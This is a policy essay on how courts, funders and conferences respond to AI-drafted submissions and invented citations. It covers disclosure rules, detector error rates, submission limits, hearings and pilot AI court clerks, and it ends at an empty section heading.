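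Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had an estimated 712 at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

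Most of the people who filed this material had no lawyer, but lawyers received the heavier penalties. Of the 50 latest decisions in an early May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 involved self-represented litigants and 18 involved lawyers. None of the self-represented litigants had to pay anything. Judges warned 16 of them, and a few lost the argument or motion that relied on an invented case. Nine of the 18 lawyers received financial penalties of $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Judges also struck out lawyers' briefs, sent them for training or reported them to the bar. The database lists professional products, LexisNexis or CoCounsel, in three of the lawyers' cases.

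Three of the remaining four decisions concerned adjudicators who had themselves apparently relied on invented cases. Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in a murder case, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award. India's supreme court was looking into a tribunal's order.

The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. But some of it probably reflects delays in finding cases. The database grew by about 1,620 entries between late December and late November, while the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. Most of the 230 extra entries must be older decisions that Charlotin found later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise too.

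Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases. Vaquill, a legal AI company, reports that by October 2026, 1,492 of the database's entries were from the US. By comparison, self-represented litigants now take part in more than 40,000 federal cases a year. But the database can include an invented citation only if someone noticed it and a judge wrote about it.

Counts for Britain are smaller. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

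Invented citations are a much larger problem in science. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. They were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career researchers. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Journals rely on unpaid reviewers, who mostly don't check references and lack an opposing lawyer's incentive to look up every citation.

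### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What the writer must do | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Say that AI was used | Northern District of Texas, Canada's Federal Court, ICLR 2026 |
| Verification | Check the submission and answer for its accuracy | US Federal Rule 11, ICML |
| Prohibition | Avoid AI for some or all of the text | Affidavits in New South Wales, applications to NIH |
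| No special rule | Follow the rules that applied before AI | Fifth Circuit, European Research Council |

Where there is "no special rule", people usually still have a duty to be accurate. Many courts combine the categories, for example by asking lawyers to disclose AI use and confirm that they checked the citations.

### American courts

Federal Rule 11 long predates language models. Anyone who signs a court filing, including a self-represented litigant, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. A made-up case can't satisfy that rule, whether a person or a language model invented it.

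Some judges have imposed further requirements. In May 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Other judges followed with standing orders, which apply to every case before the judge who issues them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) reproduces a May 2025 order by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania. It requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose any use of generative AI, identify the passages it generated, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they verified every citation.

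Starr's whole district, the Northern District of Texas, adopted a shorter rule in 2024. A party that prepares a brief with generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page", under a set heading. The judge can then ask which parts the AI prepared.

The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from that district, proposed a certificate much like Starr's in November 2023 but decided in June 2024 not to adopt a special rule. It reminded lawyers and litigants that they already had to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. A lawyer in Dallas may therefore have to disclose AI use in the trial court but not on appeal.

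A state court case shows the advantage of a rule that applies regardless of where the text came from. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer couldn't explain them and denied that generative AI had written that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court never established where the fictitious cases came from. It didn't need to, because lawyers have to verify citations whether or not they use AI. The court removed the citations and the accompanying arguments, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

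Some states are writing this duty into their procedural rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

### England, Canada and New South Wales

England's leading judgment is *Ayinde* (June 2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases where lawyers had relied on legal authorities that didn't exist. The court applied lawyers' existing professional duties. The available sanctions include public criticism, an order to pay costs, striking out the case, contempt proceedings, and referral to a regulator or the police.

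The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, then considered whether lawyers should also have to declare AI use. Its October 2026 final report recommended against a general duty to declare it in pleadings (the documents that set out each side's case) or written arguments. It also rejected a general duty to name the tools used, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

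In its interim report, the Council reasoned that lawyers would find it hard to say what counts as using AI, because legal software increasingly has it built in, and that a declaration could lead to more questions and delays. It added that naming the tool might suggest that the lawyer had passed responsibility to it.

The Council treated evidence differently, recommending that ordinary witnesses declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts could still use AI for the substance of a report but would have to disclose that use in enough detail for the other side to test the evidence (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). The committee that writes the court rules still has to act on these recommendations. The Council also rejected making parties ask permission to use AI (Carolino, *Report addresses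 AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, 2026).

The Council postponed the question of self-represented litigants but called for urgent work on guidance for them. They are harder to regulate because they have no professional body and, as the judges' guidance acknowledges, a chatbot may be their only source of advice. The interim report considered requiring a declaration, which would at least warn the judge about possible errors, but noted that people might ignore it.

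Canada's Federal Court requires both lawyers and self-represented litigants to declare AI-generated content. Under its May 2024 notice, if AI created any of the content in a document prepared for litigation, the first paragraph must say so. Software that only suggests changes to a person's own text is exempt. The court has also promised not to hold a declaration in itself against the person who makes it.

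New South Wales has stricter rules for evidence than for argument. An affidavit, or sworn statement, must state that AI did not generate its content. Someone who uses AI for written legal submissions must confirm in the text that every authority cited exists, is accurate and is relevant. In Singapore, people can use AI without volunteering that they did, but the court may ask them to declare that they followed the court's guidance.

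### What funders ask

NIH's notice NOT-OD-25-132 comes closest to a ban. NIH will not treat an application, or a section of one, as the applicant's original work if AI "substantially developed" it. The notice allows AI help with limited aspects of an application. If NIH discovers a breach after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation and cut off the money. The immediate trigger was a researcher who submitted about 40 applications in one round, according to MIDAS's *Grant Writing with AI*, a guide for University of Michigan researchers. (The same notice limits how many applications each researcher can submit.)

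The word "substantially" is hard to apply. The guide sensibly suggests asking whether the applicant could defend every aim and method in front of experts without AI. But this test is the guide's interpretation, and an applicant could pass it even if a chatbot had written every sentence. Applicants can only guess whether using AI throughout a proposal as heavily as in the AI-heavy abstracts that Qian and colleagues studied would count as substantial.

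NSF lets applicants use generative AI and holds them responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of their proposals. Its December 2023 notice encourages but doesn't require them to describe how they used AI. As of early 2026, MIDAS had found no AI disclosure rules for applicants to the Defense Department, NASA or several other US agencies.

European funders rely mostly on applicants to take responsibility for their use of AI. The European Research Council's 2023 statement accepts that researchers use AI to brainstorm, search the literature, translate and revise, but holds them fully responsible as authors. UK Research and Innovation's (UKRI's) 2024 policy lets applicants use AI with caution but bars assessors from using it. Wellcome, a large British charity that funds health research, joined UKRI and others in a 2023 statement that applicants should acknowledge any AI output in their applications.

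### What conferences ask of authors

Machine-learning conferences have moved away from bans. ICML prohibited AI-generated text in papers in 2023, except as part of an experiment, though authors could still use AI to edit their own writing. It has since allowed AI drafting but holds authors responsible for everything in the paper.

Under the policy NeurIPS introduced in 2025, authors must declare a language model if it is an important or unusual part of their research method. They don't have to declare it for writing or editing. ICLR's stricter rules for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, including for writing, and authors who used one extensively without disclosing it risked rejection.

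An author who used a chatbot to polish a paper could break one conference's rules and comply with another's. Under either conference's rules, a reviewer still wouldn't know whether the paper's references are real. In January 2026 the detection company GPTZero said it had found about 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS.

### Do people disclose?

The best-known compliance figures for a court come from Canada's Federal Court, where reportedly only three or four of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 carried an AI declaration. If AI had created content in 1% of those filings, about 280 should have carried one, so compliance would have been below 2%.

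Scientists also rarely disclose AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research used a detector and found signs of AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Its submission process required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, *Nature* reported in 2025. In a larger study from the same year, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI use. They also found no significant difference in the growth of AI writing between journals with and without AI policies.

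Some people who don't disclose AI use aren't deliberately hiding it. Many never read a court's practice notices, and an author who used a chatbot to fix the grammar may not think that needs disclosing. People also seem more willing to disclose AI use when asked directly. Many applicants admitted using AI when Australia's Fair Work Commission asked them, presumably because they didn't expect the answer to affect their case.

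None of these figures show whether disclosure rules prevent errors. A lawyer who has to sign a certificate might check the citations more carefully, or might sign it without thinking. The fall in invented citations during 2026 doesn't settle this either, because better AI would also reduce them.

American federal courts are a good place to test whether the rules work. Many districts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges have an order on AI use while others in the same courthouse don't. Researchers could check every citation in a sample of filings against a case database and compare the two groups. They would have to check the citations themselves rather than count the invented cases judges catch, because a judge who cares enough to issue an order may also be better at catching them.

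### The cost of admitting it

People have a good reason not to disclose AI use if readers think less of AI-drafted text. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) showed 75 Czech lawyers and law students two one-page documents in which a tenant acknowledged a debt. People had written both, but each participant saw one labelled as human-written and the other as AI-generated, with the labels switched for half the group.

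Participants gave the documents an average correctness rating of 4.69 out of 5 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Among those who scored the two differently, 35 rated the human-labelled document higher and 7 the AI-labelled one. The AI label lowered both documents' ratings by similar amounts. The experiment dates from early 2024, when lawyers had recently been reading about cases invented by ChatGPT, and seeing the labels side by side may have drawn more attention to them. Participants were also rating a routine form rather than deciding a dispute.

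Newer experiments outside law had similar results. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was required. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. In another 2025 study, Inyoung Cheong and colleagues had almost 2,000 people rate the same human-written news article with different disclosure statements. Both the people and AI raters scored it lower when the statement mentioned AI help.

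The larger penalty for exposure gives people a reason to disclose only if exposure is likely. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers a claimant's chance of winning by 3 percentage points, and that one in 50 people who hide it get caught. Hiding it is the worse bet only if getting caught costs more than

3 / 0.02 = 150 percentage points.

Even certain defeat is a penalty of at most 100 points, so the rule would also need a fine or a ban to be worth obeying. If the chance of getting caught rose to one in five, the break-even penalty would fall to 15 points.

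A disclosure rule therefore puts the people who obey it at a disadvantage. A court can promise to ignore the disclosure, as Canada's Federal Court more or less does, but claimants cannot check whether it keeps that promise.

### What a detector adds

Running every filing through an AI detector is one way to raise the chance of getting caught. Suppose AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 filings and the detector flags 90% of those 2,000.

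| Human-written filings wrongly flagged | AI-written filings caught | False accusations | Total flags | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 1,880 | 4% |
| 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 | 18% |

At the 5% error rate, almost one in five people accused is innocent. That share also rises if fewer people use AI. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 filings, a detector with a 1% error rate would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, so 35% of its flags would be false.

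Some detectors wrongly flag less than 1% of human-written text, as Pangram did on Shah and Levy's older court complaints, but the errors may fall mostly on second-language writers. Of the 8,000 human-written filings in the example, suppose 1,000 come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those and 0.43% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but second-language writers wrote 50 of the 80 wrongly flagged filings.

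Even when a detector correctly flags a text as AI-written, the flag may not prove that anyone broke a rule. Most of these courts allow AI drafting, so a flag shows a breach only where a disclosure rule applies and the person did not disclose the AI use. At NIH, the detector would have to show that AI had substantially developed the application, and no detector can tell whether the idea for the experiment came from the scientist or the chatbot. A flag may be a good reason to check the references, but it is poor grounds for rejecting an application or fining someone.

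Checking citations avoids most of these problems. Of the 50 decisions from Charlotin's database, 40 involved at least one invented case, which a search of court records could have exposed. Free Law Project, the American non-profit where Hicks works, builds free tools for these checks. The other ten decisions involved errors such as false quotations from real cases, misdescribed rulings or invented exhibits, which take longer to find because someone has to read the source. A court that only checks whether cases exist may therefore see fewer invented cases while these other errors remain.

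### Does the reader need to know?

The case for disclosure is that it helps busy readers decide what to check. A judge who knows that a chatbot wrote a brief can check its citations first, and so can the other side. This is useful if AI-drafted briefs contain more errors than others and people disclose honestly. People who disclose now are probably among the more careful, so a judge who checked only their briefs would miss most of the invented cases.

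Requiring accuracy but not disclosure of AI use is easiest to defend for legal arguments. If the cited cases are real and the reasoning is sound, the correct ruling is the same whether a lawyer, a trainee or Claude wrote the paragraph. Lawyers have always signed work that other people drafted. An AI label would give judges a reason to discount a good argument and wouldn't make a bad one easier to refute.

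Evidence is different, because a witness's own words help show what they remember. Bot Mutiny relays a *Guardian* account of a police officer in England who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother in an assault case and asked for a personal statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". Even if every fact in such a statement were accurate, the judge would get a false impression of how she had described events. Checking the facts wouldn't reveal that, so a rule about how people write such statements makes sense.

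A grant application is partly an argument for a project and partly a sample of the applicant's thinking, so a funder has some reason to care where the ideas came from, but much less reason to care who corrected the grammar. Funders could usefully ask applicants whether AI proposed the hypothesis or the design, though applicants would have an incentive to say no.

The distinction between argument and evidence is hardest to apply to people without lawyers, who are both advocate and witness. A tenant suing over a $400 deposit may describe the damp, quote the lease and argue for a refund in the same document. If she asks a chatbot to make it stronger, the chatbot may distort her evidence while improving her argument. She would find it hard to declare that AI had not influenced the substance, especially if she had used it to translate her account. A court could instead ask her to confirm that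 the facts are true to the best of her memory, let her use AI for the rest, and check the citations itself in a free database.

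## Should adjudication be redesigned?

Funders and conferences have the strongest case for changing their procedures, because they can accept only some of what they receive and are running short of reviewers. Courts have less reason to, since judges can already dismiss weak claims and restrict people who abuse the process. Almost none of the changes so far have been tested against a comparison group, so it is hard to say which ones work.

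### The case for leaving procedures alone

AI drafting lets people bring cases they would otherwise have dropped, and some of those cases are good. In the US federal courts, the number of quick settlements for people without lawyers has more than doubled. Defendants can still reply, judges still dismiss claims with no legal basis, and Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of the cases. A new procedure would burden everyone to deal with the minority who file too much.

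Courts can also restrict that minority directly. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, describes a Florida man, a former lawyer convicted of fraud, who allegedly swamped a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. In November an appeal court barred him from filing anything more in his case on his own behalf, which left everyone else's access unchanged. But a court can impose such a bar only after somebody has dealt with the excessive filings.

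### The case for change

Readers can now infer less from polished writing, and they have no more time to read than before. Shah and Levy give the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023 and temporarily stopped taking them. Unlike a magazine, which can also hire more editors, a federal court cannot stop accepting cases or add judges on its own.

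Leaving the rules alone therefore also harms people waiting for their cases to be heard, because time a judge spends on irrelevant AI-generated law is time not spent on other cases, such as evictions. *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a warning to this effect from Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal, who also said that AI had introduced problems of access to justice.

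Having too much to read and learning too little from the prose are different problems, and a fix for one can make the other worse. Limiting submissions doesn't help an office tell which polished complaints are true. A hearing might, but it takes longer than reading a letter.

### When is an extra safeguard worth it?

American law has a test for this kind of trade-off. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits without a hearing first. The court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a wrong decision, how much a prior hearing would reduce that risk, and the cost to the public. It ruled that the hearing could come after the payments stopped.

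In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required a hearing before the government cut off welfare payments, partly because most recipients couldn't write effectively or get professional help. Six years later, in *Mathews*, it thought written evidence was good enough for disability cases, because those decisions depend largely on doctors' reports and the agency's questionnaire told people what information to give. With AI drafting, people who couldn't put their case in writing now can, but the adjudicator learns less about the case from how they put it.

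The test applies to government decisions that take away something a person has a legal claim to, so it doesn't bind a conference or a private bank. But anyone can use the reasoning. Roughly, a safeguard is worth having if

(reduction in the chance of a mistake) × (cost of a mistake) > cost of the safeguard.

In the earlier signalling example, an adjudicator who judged 1,000 claims by their writing alone got 200 wrong before AI and gets at least 300 wrong after it. Suppose that a phone call always reveals the truth and costs the office $100. Before AI, calling every claimant is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $100/0.2 = $500. After AI, the threshold falls to $100/0.3 ≈ $333. This strengthens the case for checking, but a $70 overdraft dispute still doesn't justify the call. If the office is short of staff, the real cost is above $100, because each call also delays someone else's case.

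### Limits on how much people can submit

Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, including resubmissions (NIH, 2025). The agency said it set the limit because its reviewers were under strain and a few people were submitting very large numbers of applications, some possibly generated by AI.

The number of NIH applications has kept growing. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency reviewed a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round, and the January 2027 round had already passed 35,000 before the small-business deadlines. NIH doesn't explain the rise, but some applications may have moved between rounds because a government shutdown disrupted review meetings in autumn 2025.

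NIH's limit of six applications per researcher per year was unlikely to hold down the total number of applications, because NIH expected it to affect relatively few researchers. If 10,000 researchers go from one application a year to two, NIH gets 10,000 more applications without anyone exceeding the limit. The limit is still easy to defend under the *Mathews* test, because it costs almost nothing to run and a researcher with seven good ideas can submit the best six.

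The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has a stricter limit of five submissions per author for 2027. The organizers also made submissions public and removed authors' anonymity, hoping that people would send finished work they were willing to stand behind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contained 1,665 submissions.

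STOC received twice as many submissions as the year before, while two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%. STOC might have grown even more without its limit on papers per author, but nobody can know because the limit applied to everyone. Even if each paper had only one reader, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 papers to read. Because the limit applies to each author separately, ten colleagues who used to write together could submit fifty papers by writing alone. STOC's call for papers lets authors ask the committee's chair for an exception if the limit treats them unfairly.

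ICLR's 2027 rules restrict newcomers the most. Each author can be on only one paper where none of the authors has published in a major conference or journal in the field. Everyone is also limited to 20 papers, and if an author exceeds that limit, ICLR chooses at random which of their papers to reject.

In a post explaining their reasons, ICLR's organizers say that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review, so these papers took up reviewers' time without supplying any. The organizers rejected a quarter of them without a full review, and the rest succeeded about half as often as papers by committee members. But only about 40% of the papers without a qualified author had authors with more than one such paper, so the rule would have removed less than 8% of all submissions that year (0.2 × 0.4). Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 papers. STOC's organizers put the total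 for ICLR 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000, and such limits can do little about growth on that scale.

A newcomer with three good papers loses two chances, and ICLR concedes that many papers from this group were excellent. The rule also tempts established researchers to lend their names to work they didn't do, which helps only newcomers with connections. The organizers are looking for such arrangements and have asked people to report them. They argue that reviewers' attention is so scarce that the alternative would be worse for nearly everyone. That seems right if the choice is between one careful review and three careless ones.

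Page limits deal with reading time more directly. If submissions double in number but halve in length, the total amount to read stays the same. Page limits also stop people from getting around a limit on the number of submissions by making each one longer. Most complainants would lose nothing, since ombudsmen already ask them to write less. A complicated case may need more room, and courts with length limits usually let a party ask for it.

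### Fees, deposits and costs orders

Filing fees can reduce the number of claims, but they can also deter people with valid ones. Between 2013 and 2017, workers in Britain had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim through an employment tribunal. Claims fell by about two-thirds. The UK Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017 because they prevented access to justice, and noted that the share of claims that succeeded had fallen since the fees were introduced. If the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases, that share should have risen.

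Whether someone pays a fee depends as much on what they can afford as on how good their case is. Under the *Mathews* test, a flat fee saves public money but raises the risk of error, because some good claims go unheard. Waivers for poor people reduce the harm but add paperwork. Even a high fee may not stop filings from growing. The filing fee in US federal courts is about double the median in state courts, as Shah and Levy note, but self-represented filings still rose.

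Fees on repeat filers are easier to defend. The Financial Ombudsman Service's fee for professional representatives seems to have reduced complaints, and customers still pay nothing. Representatives may refuse small or difficult cases to avoid the fee, but customers can still bring those cases themselves.

A deposit can instead target weak arguments. In British employment tribunals, a judge who thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success can look into what the person can pay and then order a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with it. People get the money back unless they lose for substantially the reasons the judge gave. This protects good claims much better than a flat fee does, but it saves only hearing time, because a judge still has to read the claim first.

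In *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*, So (2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, wants UK judges to use costs orders against weak AI-written claims. He argues that AI has changed the economics of litigation. A costs order makes one side pay the other's legal expenses, which puts the burden on the person who caused them. But the threat means little to someone with no money, and it may frighten off someone with modest savings and a good claim. Judges could reduce that risk by warning people whose claims look hopeless before costs build up.

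### Getting facts from forms

A form that asks for the date of the deposit, the date and amount of each fee, and a copy of the statement reduces the influence of fluent prose. The handler finds the facts in the same place in every complaint and can see from an empty box what is missing. The office pays to design the form once, and each complainant spends a few minutes filling it in, so it passes the *Mathews* test even for small claims.

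Courts and benefit agencies have used forms for decades, but apparently no trial has tested whether forms reduce the presentation effect. Cohen-Sasson found fewer signs of AI writing in court complaints on standard forms than in freely written ones, though that may only be because a form leaves less text in which to detect them. Researchers could test forms cheaply by repeating the experiments of Shin and colleagues, with half the volunteers reading letters and half reading the same facts in a form. If forms work, ChatGPT's editing should make less difference in the second group.

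Forms suit common problems, but a person with an unusual problem may find that none of the boxes fit. A bank customer whose ex-husband opened an account in her name could tick "fraud" or "account opening", but neither would record the important fact that he did it. A text box for anything else would help, as long as someone reads it. It would bring back some of the prose that the form replaced, but a 200-word limit would keep it short.

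An office could go further by having one employee extract the facts and documents from a complaint and another decide the remedy without seeing the original letter. This separates evidence from prose more completely than asking one person to score each. Conference reviewers already score soundness and presentation separately, and their overall ratings still tend to follow both. The two-person method takes more staff time, and the extractor may miss or soften something. It would make most sense when a few thousand dollars are at stake, where a mistake matters but a hearing would be too expensive.

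### Hearings, interviews and videos

Asking people questions is the most reliable way to find out what they know, because they can't prepare for every follow-up. Courts and tribunals have long done this, and the European Research Council interviews applicants who reach its final stage. The main obstacle is staff time. An office with 10,000 complaints a year would need about two more full-time employees to spend 20 minutes on the phone with each complainant.

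Hearings also favour confident speakers. A nervous witness, or one speaking a second language, may seem evasive when telling the truth, so a hearing can replace an advantage for good writers with one for good speakers. Short factual questions reduce this problem, because charm helps less in answering "What day did your wages arrive?" than "Tell me why you deserve a refund." Offices can also provide interpreters and let people send a written correction afterwards.

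Every 2027 submission to STOC needs a recorded video talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper, and the organizers treat a paper without one as withdrawn. They want to know whether authors understand their own results, since people can now generate proofs they can't explain. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides and editing, but a listed author has to be visible and give the talk.

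Watching every video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours per committee member. STOC doesn't require reviewers to watch any of them, but lets them reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. This puts a lot of weight on presentation, which especially disadvantages shy people and those who speak English as a second language. The organizers reply that production quality doesn't count and that a conference needs speakers who can answer questions about their work.

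A recording can't test that very well, because an author can read out a script that a chatbot wrote. A ten-minute live call with each borderline paper's authors would show more and take less of the reviewers' time than watching every video. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know what the videos changed. The organizers call the policies experiments and plan to keep the ones that work, but the rules apply to all authors, so without a comparison group the organizers will have to judge mostly by impression.

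### Fewer decimal places at NIH

NIH reviewers now score each application from 1 to 9, and the panel's average goes to the applicant and to the staff who decide on funding. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes that the panel still produce the score but that everyone outside it see only a category. The top quarter would be "most competitive", the next quarter "competitive" and the rest "not discussed".

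The agency's reasons don't involve AI. It argues that scores can't distinguish well between similar applications and that staff should also weigh health priorities and the balance of research. But the change would move the cutoff at which slightly better prose matters. Suppose that better prose moves an application from the 12th percentile to the 9th. If NIH funded only the top 10%, this would win the grant, but under the proposal the application is "most competitive" either way. An application that moves from the 27th to the 24th would gain more than before, because it would enter the top category.

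Society for Neuroscience (2026) objects that the plan would withhold information NIH already has from people who need it. Council members could no longer see when officials had passed over a much better application in the top category, and applicants would find it harder to know how close they had come. Applicants would still get the written critiques, and NIH points out that other American science agencies already work without such scores. These points answer the complaint about feedback better than the one about accountability. NIH could address both complaints by publishing scores with margins of error, which would discourage people from reading too much into small differences. Comments closed on 13 October, and the plan remains a proposal.

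To cope with record numbers of applications, most NIH panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of them instead of about half. For 35,000 applications, that means roughly 11,000 discussions instead of 17,500. Applications in the middle third can still be funded, but based only on three written reviews. This saves time but gives panel members fewer chances to point out flaws in a well-written proposal.

### Drafting help for everyone

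If chatbots help people who write badly, offices could offer one to everybody. A tool inside a complaints portal could ask for a missing date, request a bank statement and produce a short summary for the customer to approve. Shin and colleagues favour wider access to such tools, and unlike a general chatbot, one inside a portal can be built around what its handlers need.

Conferences have tried something similar. For its 2026 meeting, STOC offered authors an optional review from a tool built on Google's Gemini that checks mathematical rigor, and the committee never saw the results. Confidentiality matters just as much for complaints, because a customer may tell the tool that she might have misread the fee notice, and the bank shouldn't be able to read that conversation.

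A bank that helps customers write complaints against itself has a conflict of interest, and its tool might steer them towards asking for less. A regulator or ombudsman could run the tool instead, at public expense. That would solve the problem of unequal help, but it would probably worsen the problem of volume by bringing in more complaints. The additional complaints would at least be shorter and easier to check than the ones people now produce with their own chatbots.

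In court, knowing what to do and by when often matters more than how well people draft their filings. Stanford Law School's *Justice for All* describes a Los Angeles tenant who moved out and stopped paying rent after his ceiling collapsed. His landlord sued, and he missed the deadline to answer, which was in the fine print. Court clerks see people struggle with such problems every day but can't give legal advice because they aren't lawyers. The court is now working with Stanford to make its services easier to use.

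Legal help has better evidence behind it than most of these measures. Shah and Levy cite experimental evidence that it materially improves results. But it is expensive, and there will never be enough lawyers for everyone with a $400 dispute. A court could reserve lawyers for evictions and lost benefits, where the private interest weighs most under the *Mathews* test, and use plain letters and text reminders for everyone else. The tenant in Los Angeles, for example, would have benefited more from a deadline reminder than from a well-drafted answer two weeks late.

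### Audits of similar cases

An audit would check directly whether people with the same facts get the same result. A regulator could take complaints that a bank had already decided, rewrite half of them in more polished prose without changing the facts, and have handlers decide them all again without knowing which had been rewritten. If the polished versions won more often, the regulator could tell the bank to retrain its staff or change its complaint form.

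No complaints office appears to have published an audit like this, though the volunteer experiments come close. If 40% of ordinary complaints win relief, an audit would need about 1,500 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Only a large company or a regulator could manage that many. Having handlers decide matched versions of the same complaint would reduce the number needed.

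The bank could object that no two cases are the same and that a rewrite might change the meaning. The audit can largely avoid these problems by using two versions of one case and having people check the rewrites. Handlers might also behave better because they know about the audit, so the test cases should arrive through the ordinary computer system with their usual work. The company or regulator pays the whole cost, and complainants don't have to do anything, which is a large advantage over fees, forms and hearings.

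### More active judges

A judge can ask for the facts instead of waiting for the parties to present them well. Small-claims judges often do this. In a dispute over a deposit, the judge might tell both sides to bring the lease, bank records and photographs, then question each side in turn. The tenant needs less skill as an advocate, and the landlord's lawyer gains less from a long brief.

Asking the parties questions at the start takes up judges' scarce time, although a few questions could prevent months of irrelevant filings. A judge who helps one side can also look biased. Sending both sides the same standard questions, limited to what the law requires, reduces that risk.

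Active judging would help most in debt cases, where the defendant often doesn't reply. Some US states already make debt buyers file proof of the debt before they can win by default. The buyer has to find the documents, which is reasonable because it is asking the court to order somebody to pay. This requirement can protect people who never open the summons, whom free drafting can't help.

### AI sorting with human decisions

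Two large Californian courts are testing an AI system from Learned Hand, which uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, six judges in Los Angeles and their research attorneys use it mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement and doesn't use the tool for tentative rulings. In the company's announcement on Business Wire, the court promises that the tool will not replace judicial decision-making.

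This goes beyond sorting, since a tentative ruling is a draft of the decision. A planned test in England is closer to sorting. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants* reports that the Ministry of Justice wants AI to analyse material in Crown Court cases, do legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial. Moving a ready case forward is less risky than suggesting who should win, because a mistake usually causes a delay that someone can correct.

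Neither test has shown yet that judges decide faster or better. Learned Hand tests its system for accuracy and bias but hasn't published the results. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the court was testing the tool on motions judges had already decided, although the contract also permits its use in live cases. Old motions are a sensible place to start, because the court can compare the AI's draft with the actual ruling. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that either was right, so the court should also have other judges review the cases where the draft and the ruling differed.

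One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters, which investigated the tests, that courts might "get stuck" on the tool's initial analysis. AI judges can also be easy to persuade, so an AI summary of a well-written brief might sway a judge who never reads the original. The company's founder replies that courts can't hire people fast enough and that software is easier to test for bias than a person is. His point about testing holds only if someone publishes the tests. Until then, judges could form a provisional view before opening the AI's draft, at least in a random sample of cases, to see how often the draft changes their minds.

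Sorting complaints by AI detector would be a bad way to save time. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study in which one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. If a court sent flagged complaints to the back of the queue, the choice of settings would largely determine who was delayed. Even with a perfect detector, the court would delay a tenant who had a good case but used a chatbot to draft the complaint. Sorting complaints by what they are missing, such as a lease or a ground for jurisdiction, avoids both problems.

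### Drawing lots for grants

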